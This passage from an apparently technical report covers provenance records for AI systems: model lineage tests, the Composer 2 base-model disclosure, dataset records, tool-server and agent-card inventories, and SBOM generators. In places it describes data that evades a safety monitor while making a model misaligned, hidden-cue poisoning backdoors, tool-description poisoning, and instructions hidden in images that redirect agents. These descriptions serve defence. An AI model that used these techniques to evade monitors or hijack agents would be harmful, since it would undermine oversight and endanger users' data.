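An auditor may also suspect that a company built its model on somebody else's without saying so. The two models are expected to differ in this case, so the auditor looks for traces of the original that survive further training. A simple approach is to send the same prompts to both models and count how often their answers agree. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, since many sentences have an obvious next word, so the auditor checks whether the suspected parent agrees with the company's model clearly more often than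 a set of unrelated models does.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) reruns one such test, which Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025, on 176 language models. The test missed 14 of 160 descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs, so a match is better evidence than a failure to match. But an auditor who has no particular suspect and compares one model with a few thousand unrelated candidates should expect about one false match, and Hugging Face has over two million models.

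Other tests make different demands:

- *Stemma* (2026) requires the parent's logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word. An outsider can get these if the parent is open-weight, but usually not if it is hosted. The method also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspected child to evade the test.
- *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of likely parents, which suits merged models. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.
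- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. Models remember recent examples better than old ones, so a derivative's text carries a faint trace of the order in which the original model saw its data. Developers shuffle that order randomly, so an unrelated model should match it only by chance, which lets the tester set the false-alarm rate in advance.

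The assumption that nobody is trying to evade the test is the hardest to accept, because a company that wants to hide its base model has a reason to evade it. The method based on training order has a more practical limit, since the tester needs to know the order. A developer that logged the order can look for unacknowledged copies of its own model, but a customer who wants to know what is inside a product usually can't use this method.

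Detecting that two models are related is also easier than reconstructing their family tree. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the distance between image models' fingerprints with their distance in the documented tree, using 13 public models and 5 merges. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs in the same order. Such a fingerprint can suggest where to look for a model's origins, but it would be a poor way to fill in a missing "derived from" field.

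### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, released its own model, Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) attributes the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run", but it doesn't name the base model, which was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Customers learned from another user that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that, within hours of the launch, a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a program on a local machine and found the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed the finding. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only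 about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and that the rest had gone into Cursor's own training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's site, both name Kimi K2.5 as the base.

Cursor appears to have had permission to use the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership. But nothing in the launch announcement suggested to customers that the model had an outside parent. A business that wrote an AIBOM that day would probably have entered Cursor as the producer and left the lineage empty, with no particular reason to mark it as a known unknown.

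The developer found a name that Cursor had left in its traffic, without using any of the tests described above. Cursor could have removed the name by relabelling the model on its own servers, which would have left a derivation test as the main option. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, so an auditor could have met the requirement for logits. But Cursor had trained the model heavily, and later training weakens the traces of earlier training, so the published error rates may be too low for a case like this.

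The successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's weights, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. Since the disclosure, a customer can record the parent model but still has to write "unknown" for the data Cursor added.

### Sources, licences and processing history of datasets

A useful dataset record covers where the data came from, what its owners allow, and what people did to it afterwards. For the 4,000 refund decisions behind the shop's checker, the source is the shop's own support system over a stated period. The permitted uses depend on what customers agreed to. Staff might have removed duplicates, then run a program to delete names, then corrected some of the decisions by hand. For each step, the shop can record the hash of the input, the version of any program used, and the hash of the output. If the program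 that deletes names later turns out to miss some, the shop can use these records to find the datasets it processed.

Public datasets are hard to trace because people keep combining and republishing them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets back to their original creators, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that more than 70% of the licence entries on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. A company that copied its licence field from one of those sites would often end up with a blank or incorrect entry.

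A correct licence entry can also mislead. In 2024 the same group published an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had a restrictive licence, yet over 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. Whoever assembles a dataset chooses a licence for the collection, but the original web pages and recordings keep their own terms. A record therefore needs to include the sources' licences too, much as an SBOM needs to include transitive dependencies as well as direct ones.

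Hashes work well for fixed files, but many collections change. The shop, for example, edits its policy documents every week. One solution is to hash each document separately, put the hashes in a fixed order, and then hash the whole list. The final hash identifies the collection as it was that day. Comparing the lists from two days shows which documents staff added, removed or edited. If the assistant suddenly starts approving refunds it used to refuse, the shop can check whether the rules changed before blaming the model.

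Some datasets consist mainly of web addresses. The list's hash stays the same when page owners change or remove their pages, so two companies can download the same dataset a year apart and train on different material. To detect the difference, each company would have to hash the content it downloaded.

If a customer asks the shop to erase a past refund case, the shop can remove it and record a new hash for the remaining 3,999 cases. But version 3 of the checker was trained on all 4,000, so its record should keep the old hash, even though nobody can recompute it once the case is gone.

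### What a complete dataset record would show

Suppose the shop had every source, licence and processing step in order, and had also screened each example for harmful content. It would be well placed to answer questions about copyright and privacy, but would know much less about how the trained model will behave.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write training data for a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed a safety monitor and still made the small model misaligned, meaning prone to harmful behaviour. The team deliberately made the test one-sided, and Anthropic uses several defences besides this type of monitor. Still, a bill of materials entry such as "screened, nothing found" is weaker evidence that a dataset is safe than it looks.

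*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding clean data to poisoned data sometimes strengthened the poison, contrary to the usual assumption that clean data dilutes it. In one experiment, the planted trait was harmless: answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never did so. When the researchers added clean examples to the poisoned ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a hidden cue, and never without it. In an experiment with a harmful trait, the share of misaligned answers in the presence of the cue rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

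The language-model experiments used small models, with about four and eight billion parameters, and the increase in the harmful trait was modest. But the result undermines one natural use of dataset records, checking each dataset once and reusing the verdict. Clarke and colleagues point out that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and create a backdoor in another. A suspicious dataset could look safe even after a test model is trained on it alone.

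An AIBOM would therefore have to list everything that went into a training run, including the version and amount of each dataset, and link the list to the resulting model. SPDX and CycloneDX can already record such links. If someone discovered a problem in one model, investigators could use the list to find others trained with the same combination of inputs. They couldn't use it to predict the problem, and a quick test of the finished model might also miss it, because the backdoors in these experiments almost never showed without the cue.

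The same applies to routine updates. If the shop adds next quarter's refund decisions to its old ones and trains version 4 of the checker, the hashes and licences it recorded for the old data remain valid, but its safety tests of version 3 don't show that version 4 is safe, even if every new example is clean.

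## Recording tools, tool servers and sub-agents

The company that runs the refund assistant's email tool server can rewrite a tool's description at any time, and the planner may act on the new text. A record that covered only the assistant's models and data would not show the change.

### How a tool description reaches the model

Suppose the email server offers a single tool, "send email". The tool has a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs it accepts: a recipient, a subject and a body. The assistant's software copies all of this into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. To write to a customer, the planner fills in the three inputs, and the software passes them to the server.

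A tool's description and schema both affect what the agent does. If someone adds "always copy this address" to the description, the model may treat it as an instruction. If the schema accepts any recipient address, a customer could include a different address in a message and perhaps get the planner to write to it. A copy of the March 2025 MCP specification, hosted by Glama (2025), warns developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

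The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification also states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so an application that never asks anyone can still comply. Whether a person approves the assistant's emails therefore depends on how the shop set it up, and a reader can't infer this from the assistant's use of MCP.

The protocol helps clients keep their tool lists current. A server can offer to notify clients when the list changes, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers to state how long a client may reuse each list. But a client that fetches a new list replaces the old one, so the shop has to keep its own copies if it wants to know which tool list the planner had last month.

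A bill of materials can include a single hash of a tool server's tool names, descriptions and schemas, computed with the tools in a fixed order. It should also include the text itself, because a corrected typo and a malicious instruction both change the hash, and a reviewer has to see which it was. It should also record which account fetched the list, since a server may give different users different tools.

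### What each entry has to hold

An inventory entry for a tool server or a sub-agent needs at least nine fields.

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Who released or runs it, and how the shop checked | An impostor can use a familiar name |
| Version | The package version, or the advertised version and the date | Reports of malicious releases refer to versions |
| Endpoint | The network address, or the package's location and hash | Staff can spot calls to servers missing from the record |
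| Description hash | Hash of the names, descriptions and schemas | The text can change without a new version |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, write or run through it | This limits the harm from a mistaken call |
| Credentials | Which key or account it uses and what that key allows, but never the key itself | Staff must know which keys to replace after a breach |
| Side effects | What it changes outside the system, and whether anyone can undo it | Nobody can recall a sent email |
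| Approval rules | Which calls need a person's consent | The same tool is riskier without them |
| Delegation rights | Which agents may give it work, and whether it may pass work on | An agent can act through another agent's tools |

Permissions and credentials are easy to confuse, but a record with only the permissions can understate the risk. The shop might allow its assistant only to send emails, but give the server a key that also allows reading every email the shop has ever sent. The permissions limit what the assistant can do if its planner makes a mistake, but a dishonest server operator could still use the key to read those emails.

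For a server that runs on the shop's own machines, the package hash covers the code and the description hash covers the tool description the model reads. For a remote server, the shop has no code to hash, so the operator could change how the tool works without changing the description hash.

### What the MCP Registry checks

Public directories supply some of these entries. The MCP Registry is the official catalogue of publicly accessible tool servers. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each listing contains the server's name, where to find it, how to run it and other details such as a description. This is enough to fill in the version and endpoint. The name also helps identify the publisher. It includes a domain or GitHub account, as in com.example/server, and only someone who proves control of that domain or account can publish under it.

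This check establishes who published a server but does not examine what its code does. The Model Context Protocol registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the packages and the marketplaces that reuse its data. Its moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they learn of it but leave up servers with known security vulnerabilities. In 2025, one maintainer told the security company Socket that the project was postponing source-code scanning and measures against tool poisoning (hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description) until after the first release. The registry is still in preview.

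According to the Model Context Protocol registry's FAQ, a publisher can't change a version's metadata after publishing it. This doesn't prevent changes to a remote server itself, because the entry contains the server's address and the operator can change everything that runs there.

The registry's documentation doesn't promise a full copy of the tool descriptions. The Model Context Protocol project is also experimenting with Server Cards, short files that let a client learn about a remote server before connecting. *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)* deliberately leaves the list of tools out of the cards because clients are supposed to fetch it at run time. This makes sense for a list that may change daily, but it means the shop can't get a reliable hash of the tool descriptions from the registry or the cards.

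A publisher may attach up to four kilobytes of its own metadata to a registry entry, which could include a link to a fuller bill of materials. The registry excludes private servers, so a company has to document its internal tools itself.

### What an agent card contains

Sub-agents have a similar public description. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. An agent that supports it publishes a file called an agent card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, the card covers who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.

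specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields: name, description, version, network interfaces, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills. The provider, the security schemes and the signatures are optional. A valid card can therefore leave out the organisation behind the agent. "Skills" also promises more than the field delivers. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls it "largely a descriptive concept", meaning behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at. It doesn't grant or limit any permission, so an agent whose only listed skill is "score a claim for fraud" may be able to do a great deal more.

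Signing protects a card against tampering. AG2, a framework for building agents, explains that someone who substitutes a false card could redirect calls to another host or remove the authentication requirement. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a procedure in which the publisher puts the card's text into a standard order and signs it, and the client fetches the publisher's key and checks the signature. As with signed model weights, the client has to decide in advance which key sources to trust, because an attacker who replaces the card can also replace the key's address.

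Even a genuine card leaves out most of the information a bill of materials is meant to record. None of the required fields covers the agent's model, its tools or the other agents it relies on. This is intentional, as the A2A specification lets agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies would probably be slower to offer their agents to outsiders if they had to publish how they built them. But customers who want this information have to ask for it separately.

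### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a developer published a tool server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked properly and that the only change in version 1.0.16 was one new line of code, which secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server.

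Most of the nine fields would not have revealed this. The tool's description presumably stayed the same, so its hash would still have matched. The server could already send email, so its permissions and credentials didn't need to change. A log of network addresses might also have looked normal, since a blind copy can leave through the same email service as the original message.

The version and package hash fields would have revealed the change. A company that had recorded version 1.0.15 and its hash would have seen a mismatch as soon as someone installed 1.0.16. The mismatch alone wouldn't have looked suspicious, because every legitimate update causes one. But it could have prompted somebody to compare the two versions, and a single added line with an unfamiliar email address is easy to spot. The record's author should then have added the extra copy to the side-effects field, which would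 have been wrong if carried over unchanged from the old version.

A careful check of the publisher could have kept the package out. Postmark stated that it was not involved with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. According to Koi, the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and reused the name. Listing Postmark as the publisher was therefore wrong from the first version onwards, and anyone who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation could have discovered the error.

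Checking the publisher doesn't always help. In November 2025 the public vulnerability database OSV listed three versions of another tool server, @postman/postman-mcp-server, as malicious (*MAL-2025-190909*, 2025). The @postman npm scope belongs to Postman, a company that makes tools for developers. A customer who checked the publisher would have found the name they expected, and would have had to rely on the version and hash.

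ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded postmark-mcp on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. If these dates are right, all 15 good versions came out within about two days, so a long version history was a poor sign of reliability, and the package did not have the long period of trust that Koi describes. Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations used the package is also rough, because it assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Koi also sells a product that detects such packages.

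Once researchers had reported the package, a company could find it with an ordinary SBOM that listed it and a scanner that reads OSV. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on September 26, gives the package's name and the version at which it turned malicious. A scanner that relied on CVE numbers, the usual identifiers for software flaws, could have missed it, because Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions &gt;=1.0.16* (2025) shows that the package had none.

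### The Agent Bill of Materials

Three proposals from 2026 would extend the bill of materials to agents. The Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), from *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, is the closest of the three to an ordinary parts list. It lists model weights, prompts and tool servers alongside the usual software packages.

ABOM requires a hash of the system prompt and a note of where the prompt came from, so a company can show that its prompt hasn't changed without publishing it. A tool entry contains the name, version, permissions and a hash of the program or its manifest, and can include a signature and the date of the last security review. The provider of a hosted model would issue an attestation that ties the model's name to a particular version of the provider's service, but customers would still have to take the attestation on trust.

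The proposal includes a data schema and a program that validates records against it, but no tool to generate the records. Its claim that attacks like the Postmark one are "structurally undetectable" without an ABOM seems wrong. According to Koi, the malicious line was in the package's code, so adding it would have changed an ordinary package hash, although the survey classes the incident as tool poisoning. ABOM's additions would help more when a remote server's tool descriptions are changed without notice.

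ABOM has no fields for credentials, approval rules or delegation, so two shops that use the same model, prompt and email server could have identical ABOMs even if only one has staff approve each message. A malicious instruction would be much more dangerous in the shop without staff approval.

### Semantic MCP-BOM

*MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes a record called Semantic MCP-BOM, which describes what each tool's interface means for security. Each entry marks the tool's risky parameters, such as an email's recipient. It classes the tool as a source if the tool reads protected data, and as a sink if the tool sends data out or changes something. It also records whether the server checks risky inputs and whether it logs calls.

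The team defined six kinds of flaw. Four of them are visible in the record:

- a tool description that contains instructions for the model
- a schema that accepts any value for a risky parameter
- missing logs
- a server that doesn't check risky inputs

The other two need a trace, a log of what happened in a run. The first is forwarding protected data from a source tool to a sink tool. The record can show that an agent can read private documents and send email, but only a trace can show that it put a private document in an email. The second is letting text inside an image control a later tool call. In a small test, the researchers hid a destination in an image attachment, and the agent sent its message there in all five runs. After they restricted the permitted destinations, the agent still processed the image and sent the message, but never to the attacker's destination.

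The team completed 2,579 tests of attacks on such systems, using four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Overall, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Poisoned tool descriptions worked 22.6% of the time, malicious servers 34.5% and instructions hidden in images 38.7%. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the results may be out of date. The rates also measure how vulnerable the agents were, not how much the record helped.

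The evidence on the record itself is much thinner. The team tested whether rules based on its fields could detect the four visible kinds of flaw, and reports an F1 score of 0.727. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of warnings that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of real flaws that the rules found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

There were only 24 cases, of which 12 contained a flaw. The rules found all 12 but also gave nine false warnings, so precision was 0.571 and recall was 1. This is only slightly better than a program that warned in every case, which would have had a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.667.

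The team then hardened three servers by adding input checks, lists of permitted values and better logging. The number of findings from the record fell from 27 to 16. The success rate of real attacks fell from 75% to 50% on a cryptocurrency server and from 33.3% to zero on an email server. On the document server it rose from 8.3% to 25%, even though the number of findings dropped from nine to six. Each comparison involved only 36 runs, so the rise could be chance, but a developer who looked only at the shorter list of findings would not have known to investigate it.

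### AgentRiskBOM and the scope of an agent's authority

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a record that focuses on the agent's authority, meaning what it can access, remember, change and delegate. The format links to an ordinary SBOM and AIBOM for packages and model provenance, and adds fields for the agent's level of autonomy, tool permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps, communication with other agents, and logs. Whoever fills in the record can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, and can supply a hash in place of a confidential prompt.

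They filled in records for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. They report three main results:

- Their format covers the equivalent of 14 out of 16 capabilities, compared with 1 for an SBOM, 1.5 for an AIBOM and 2 for a machine-learning bill of materials.
- It has the fields needed to notice every applicable category of risk, whereas the SBOM view reveals 10.5% of them and the AIBOM view 20.9%.
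- When they made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, their comparison program found all 33 and classified each correctly.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because Dutta and Moharir's own schema largely defines what is counted. In 13 of the 16 capabilities, AgentRiskBOM gets full marks and every other format gets zero. Two of the 13 are a "forensic readiness score" and a comparison of changes by risk, which are features of their software. Some of the zeros are also debatable. CycloneDX's service entries already cover some of the same information, which seems worth partial credit. The 100% has a similar problem, since Dutta and Moharir chose both the fields each category needs and the fields in their format.

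The result for the 33 changes is unsurprising for a program that compares two structured files. Every change was an edit to the records, of a kind the format was designed to represent. If a developer removed an approval step from the real agent and forgot to update the record, the program would not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge both limits. They describe the result as detection of changes in declared authority and note that the record depends on accurate declarations.

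Comparing two AgentRiskBOM records is still useful. If someone gives the refund planner a new tool that issues refunds directly, the agent goes from proposing payments to making them, even though its packages and model may stay the same. Comparing the records from before and after the change could block that release until someone reviews it.

The format also produces a risk score out of 100, based on autonomy, the most powerful tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. The average was 53.5, and AutoGPT had the highest score at 71. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. But when the scores were converted into five labels, such as "moderate" and "high", only 46% of the agents got the same label from both formulas. A company could reasonably use the score to decide which agent to review first, but approving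 every agent below a certain score would be a mistake.

### Why the G7 list has no autonomy field

AgentRiskBOM treats autonomy as one of the main things to record, but the G7 list has no separate element for it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding one for the level of decision-making or autonomy. It agreed that this level was relevant to cybersecurity, might become more so as agents develop, and could help people judge the impact of a compromise. It decided against adding the element and noted that jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

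This explanation addresses who should regulate autonomy more than whether a buyer needs to know about it. A customer whose supplier has been hacked wants to know what the agent could do without approval, whichever law applies. But a single autonomy level would be hard to compare between suppliers. An agent that can send emails freely but needs approval for refunds could be rated high or low, depending on which action the supplier considered.

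Approval rules for each tool avoid this problem because they are specific enough to test. Staff can ask the agent to do something that needs approval and see whether it waits. But the G7 list has no separate element for these rules either. The shop could add them to the free text under "security controls".

### Entries for the email tool and the fraud-check agent

Suppose an outside email company runs the refund assistant's tool server remotely and the fraud-check vendor publishes a signed agent card. The shop's record might then look like this.

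| Field | Email tool server | Fraud-check agent |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The email company, confirmed in its official documentation | The vendor, confirmed in the contract |
| Version | 3.2 as advertised, checked on June 1 | 2.0, from the agent card |
| Endpoint | The address in the email company's documentation | The address in the agent card |
| Description hash | Hash of the tool list fetched on June 1 | Hash of the signed agent card |
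| Permissions | Send messages only | Read the claim and order history that the assistant sends |
| Credentials | A key that can send from the refunds address and read sent mail | A token that works only for fraud checks |
| Side effects | Sends email, which nobody can undo | Returns a score and a short explanation; what it stores is unknown |
| Approval rules | Staff approve any message that promises more than £100 | None for requests; a high score sends the claim to staff |
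| Delegation rights | None | The planner may send it claims; whether it passes them on is unknown (withheld) |
| Model, prompt and tools | Unknown, if it uses any | Unknown (withheld) |

Writing down the entries reveals that the email key can read sent mail, although the assistant only needs to send mail. The shop can ask for a send-only key, so that a leaked key wouldn't expose every customer's correspondence.

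The fraud-check column has more gaps because the vendor won't disclose the agent's model, prompt or tools, or whether it uses other agents, and the A2A protocol doesn't require the vendor to. The shop marks these fields as withheld, so the agent's dependence on provider A doesn't appear in the record.

The record also shows a possible route between the two columns. The fraud-check agent cannot use the email tool, but the planner reads its written explanation and can then send an email. An attacker who gained control of the fraud-check agent could use that explanation to tell the planner to email a particular address. Only a trace of a real run could show that this had happened, but the shop can reduce the risk now by restricting the email tool to the address on the customer's account.

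The vendor could fill some of the gaps without revealing its prompt or model. For instance, it could publish a hash of the prompt and a version label for the model, and promise to update them whenever the prompt or model changes. The shop still wouldn't know which model the agent uses, but if fraud scores suddenly shifted, it could check whether the vendor had reported a change that week.

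## Producing the record and keeping it current

If the shop wrote all its entries by hand, they would soon be out of date. Its developers update packages every week or two, the checker gets a new version each quarter, and the email company can change its tools at any time. To stay current, most of the record has to come from programs, which can get the information from the project's files, the build, the training run and the running system.

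The lock file is usually the most useful project file. A package manager writes it to pin the exact version of every package it installed, including transitive dependencies.

| Source | Input | Steps | Output | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Source code, dependency lists, lock files | Read names and versions, look up licences, convert to a standard format | Packages the developers chose, and what those packages need | Copied code, hosted models, remote tools |
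| Build | The build process, or the finished program | Log what goes into the program, or take the finished program apart | Packages that shipped | Plugins and services that the program uses later |
| Training run | Dataset, base model, settings | Log the settings and software, then hash the inputs and outputs | A record of one model | Prompts, tools and hosting |
| Running system | Loaded libraries, network traffic, tool calls | Watch for a period and merge the observations | Components that the system used | Anything it didn't use in that period, and anything on other companies' machines |

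### What generators find in project files

Most SBOM generators read project files, which is quick and doesn't require running the program. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects by creating fresh lock files and counting how many of the listed packages the generators reported.

| Generator | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found |
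|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Much of the JavaScript gap is deliberate. Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, the packages developers use to test or build software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages the program needs to run and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving them out is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what is running on a server, but less so for the team building the software, because a malicious testing package can steal credentials from a developer's computer without reaching the server.

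The tools also apply this rule unevenly. Syft does include development packages when a project uses a different JavaScript package manager. Trivy sometimes removes a development package but keeps one of its dependencies and attaches it directly to the program, so the graph shows a direct dependency that the real project doesn't have.

Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy both produced an empty SBOM. An error message would be safer than a valid file that lists nothing. On Rust projects without lock files, cdxgen found only 3.2% of the packages. None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier field.

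Prado and colleagues treated the lock file as the right answer, so their percentages don't cover components that a package manager never handled. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested such components in *Poking Around in the Dark*. They planted known components in 45 small programs, written in six languages, and ran five generators on each with default settings. The generators found most of the components that came from package managers, but none found a source file that a developer had copied into the project or recognised a C library that a program called from another language.

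The Python results matter most here because many agent frameworks are written in Python. By default, Syft and Trivy listed a Python package only if the project's dependency file gave its exact version. Reichmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 46% of these files give explicit version numbers. If the shop's file named the gateway library without a version, either tool could leave out the one package that the planner and the checker share.

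Reichmann and colleagues define a component as outside code that ships with the product or runs inside it. A generator could therefore pass all 45 tests and still miss the refund assistant's external services, such as provider A's model.

### How often generators disagree

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six SBOM generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. The tests used the tools' October 2024 versions and, a year later, their October 2025 versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. Average agreement between tools on which packages a project contains ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The tools got fewer than 20% of package licences right.

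Some of this disagreement comes from naming. Prado and colleagues found one JavaScript package that Trivy listed under its version number, cdxgen under a code for a particular revision, and Syft under a long web address. They corrected for such differences before counting, which is one reason their results look so much better.

Different versions of the same generator also produced different results. If the shop compares this month's SBOM with last month's, it should use the same version of the same generator for both. Otherwise an update to the generator could look like a change to the assistant.

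### Recording the build

A record made during the build can include components that never appear in the source code. Reichmann and colleagues mention XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's developer tool Xcode that added malicious code to apps built with it. The developers' own source code was clean. A build record would have helped if it included a hash of each developer's copy of Xcode.

A tool can also inspect the result after the build. For a system like the refund assistant, the result is often a container image, a file that holds the application and most of what it needs to run. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 public images, 51% of which contained packages that developers had installed by hand. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. They also failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that ran.

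The evidence on recording during the build is much weaker. In the tests by Reichmann and colleagues, only cdxgen and Syft found a component that the build had added, and only in Java. But the team deleted the built programs before running the generators, so these results don't show what the tools would find with access to the build.

### Recording a training run

Neither of these methods reveals what data went into a model. One way to find out is to collect the logs that developers already keep. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe a tool built on MLflow, a platform for logging training runs. It works in four steps:

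1. A developer lists the fields to fill and the sources for each, in order of preference.
2. The tool takes settings and test results from MLflow, and other details from GitHub, Kaggle or Hugging Face. If one source fails, it tries the next.
3. A language model reads the code and documentation and writes the descriptive fields, such as the model's limitations.
4. The tool converts everything to SPDX 3.0 and logs any required field that is still empty.

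The team added MLflow to eight open-source projects, ran the tool and rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and 32% as good. Fields copied from structured logs did best, while the language model sometimes invented details. A current model would probably do better than the one used, a small DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. The team graded only the fields that the tool produced, so the results don't show whether it missed a dataset or a parent model.

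When a language model fills in a record, readers may also mistake an invented limitation for a real one, whereas they would notice an empty "limitations" field. The record should therefore mark which fields a language model wrote and whether a person checked them.

A developer's own training logs are reliable only if the developer is honest. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a separate platform do the training. The developer submits a dataset, a base model and settings, but can't run their own code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. The developer therefore can't train on one dataset and declare another without breaking into the platform.

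Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, while training took 13 to 231 seconds. These were small jobs on one computer, and hashing the weights of a large language model would take longer. The paper's security evaluation discusses possible attacks and defences but doesn't give the number of unauthorised changes attempted or caught, so there are no counts to support the claim in the paper's summary that the platform reliably detects such changes to all files.

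The shop couldn't use the platform for its checker because the platform supports only classification and regression models (which predict a category or a number) built with TensorFlow. The restriction exists partly because the platform's guarantee can cover only training code that its operators have approved. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could later loosen this restriction.

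### Generating a record for somebody else's model

An organization using another developer's model usually has only the model's public page to work from. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP generator to produce AIBOMs from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On the generator's own completeness scale, the average score was 54.31 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7.

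Even the average slightly overstates how complete the records are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that every record had, such as its format and serial number. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the records and a dataset in 39.35%. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

Some fields, including intended use and the type of autonomy, were empty in every record. The generator probably missed information as often as developers left it out, since at least some of the 97,940 pages must describe what the model is for. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so a wrong dataset name scores the same as a correct one.

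### Watching the system run

The remaining method is to record what the system loads and calls while it works. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes snapshots of a job at the start, after the job has loaded its dependencies, and just before it writes its output. The program merges the snapshots into one record, which therefore includes any package the job downloads halfway through. The program's MCP and A2A modules are unrelated to the protocols of those names.

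The team tested it on statistical jobs, such as anonymising data and fitting a regression model. When they repeated a job, the outputs, environment and vulnerability findings matched 98.6% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the best of three older tools. Those tools don't produce vulnerability findings, so a fairer comparison is the share of outputs that were identical to the last byte, which was 96.4% against 72.1%. Recording used about 4% of processor capacity.

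None of these figures shows how many components the snapshots missed. The paper defines a suitable measure, the capture rate:

$$\text{capture rate} = \frac{|R \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Here $L$ is the set of libraries the job loaded and $R$ is the set in the record. The paper reports only that the share of missed components rose by 14% when the team switched off the module that records the starting environment. It doesn't give the capture rate itself, and none of the jobs involved a language model choosing its own tools.

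Uber collects data closer to what an agent's record needs. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's security system, which reads the local logs of three AI coding tools on employees' computers every hour. It reconstructs each session, including the employee's request, the model's reasoning and every tool call with its result. It also collects the tool-server settings and the list of installed packages. After ten months, the system covered more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day.

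Li and colleagues considered collecting the data at a gateway between the agents and their models or tools, but concluded that this would capture only part of the data and miss context such as the installed packages. The shop's gateway library has a similar gap, since it captures the calls to both models but not the emails that the planner sends.

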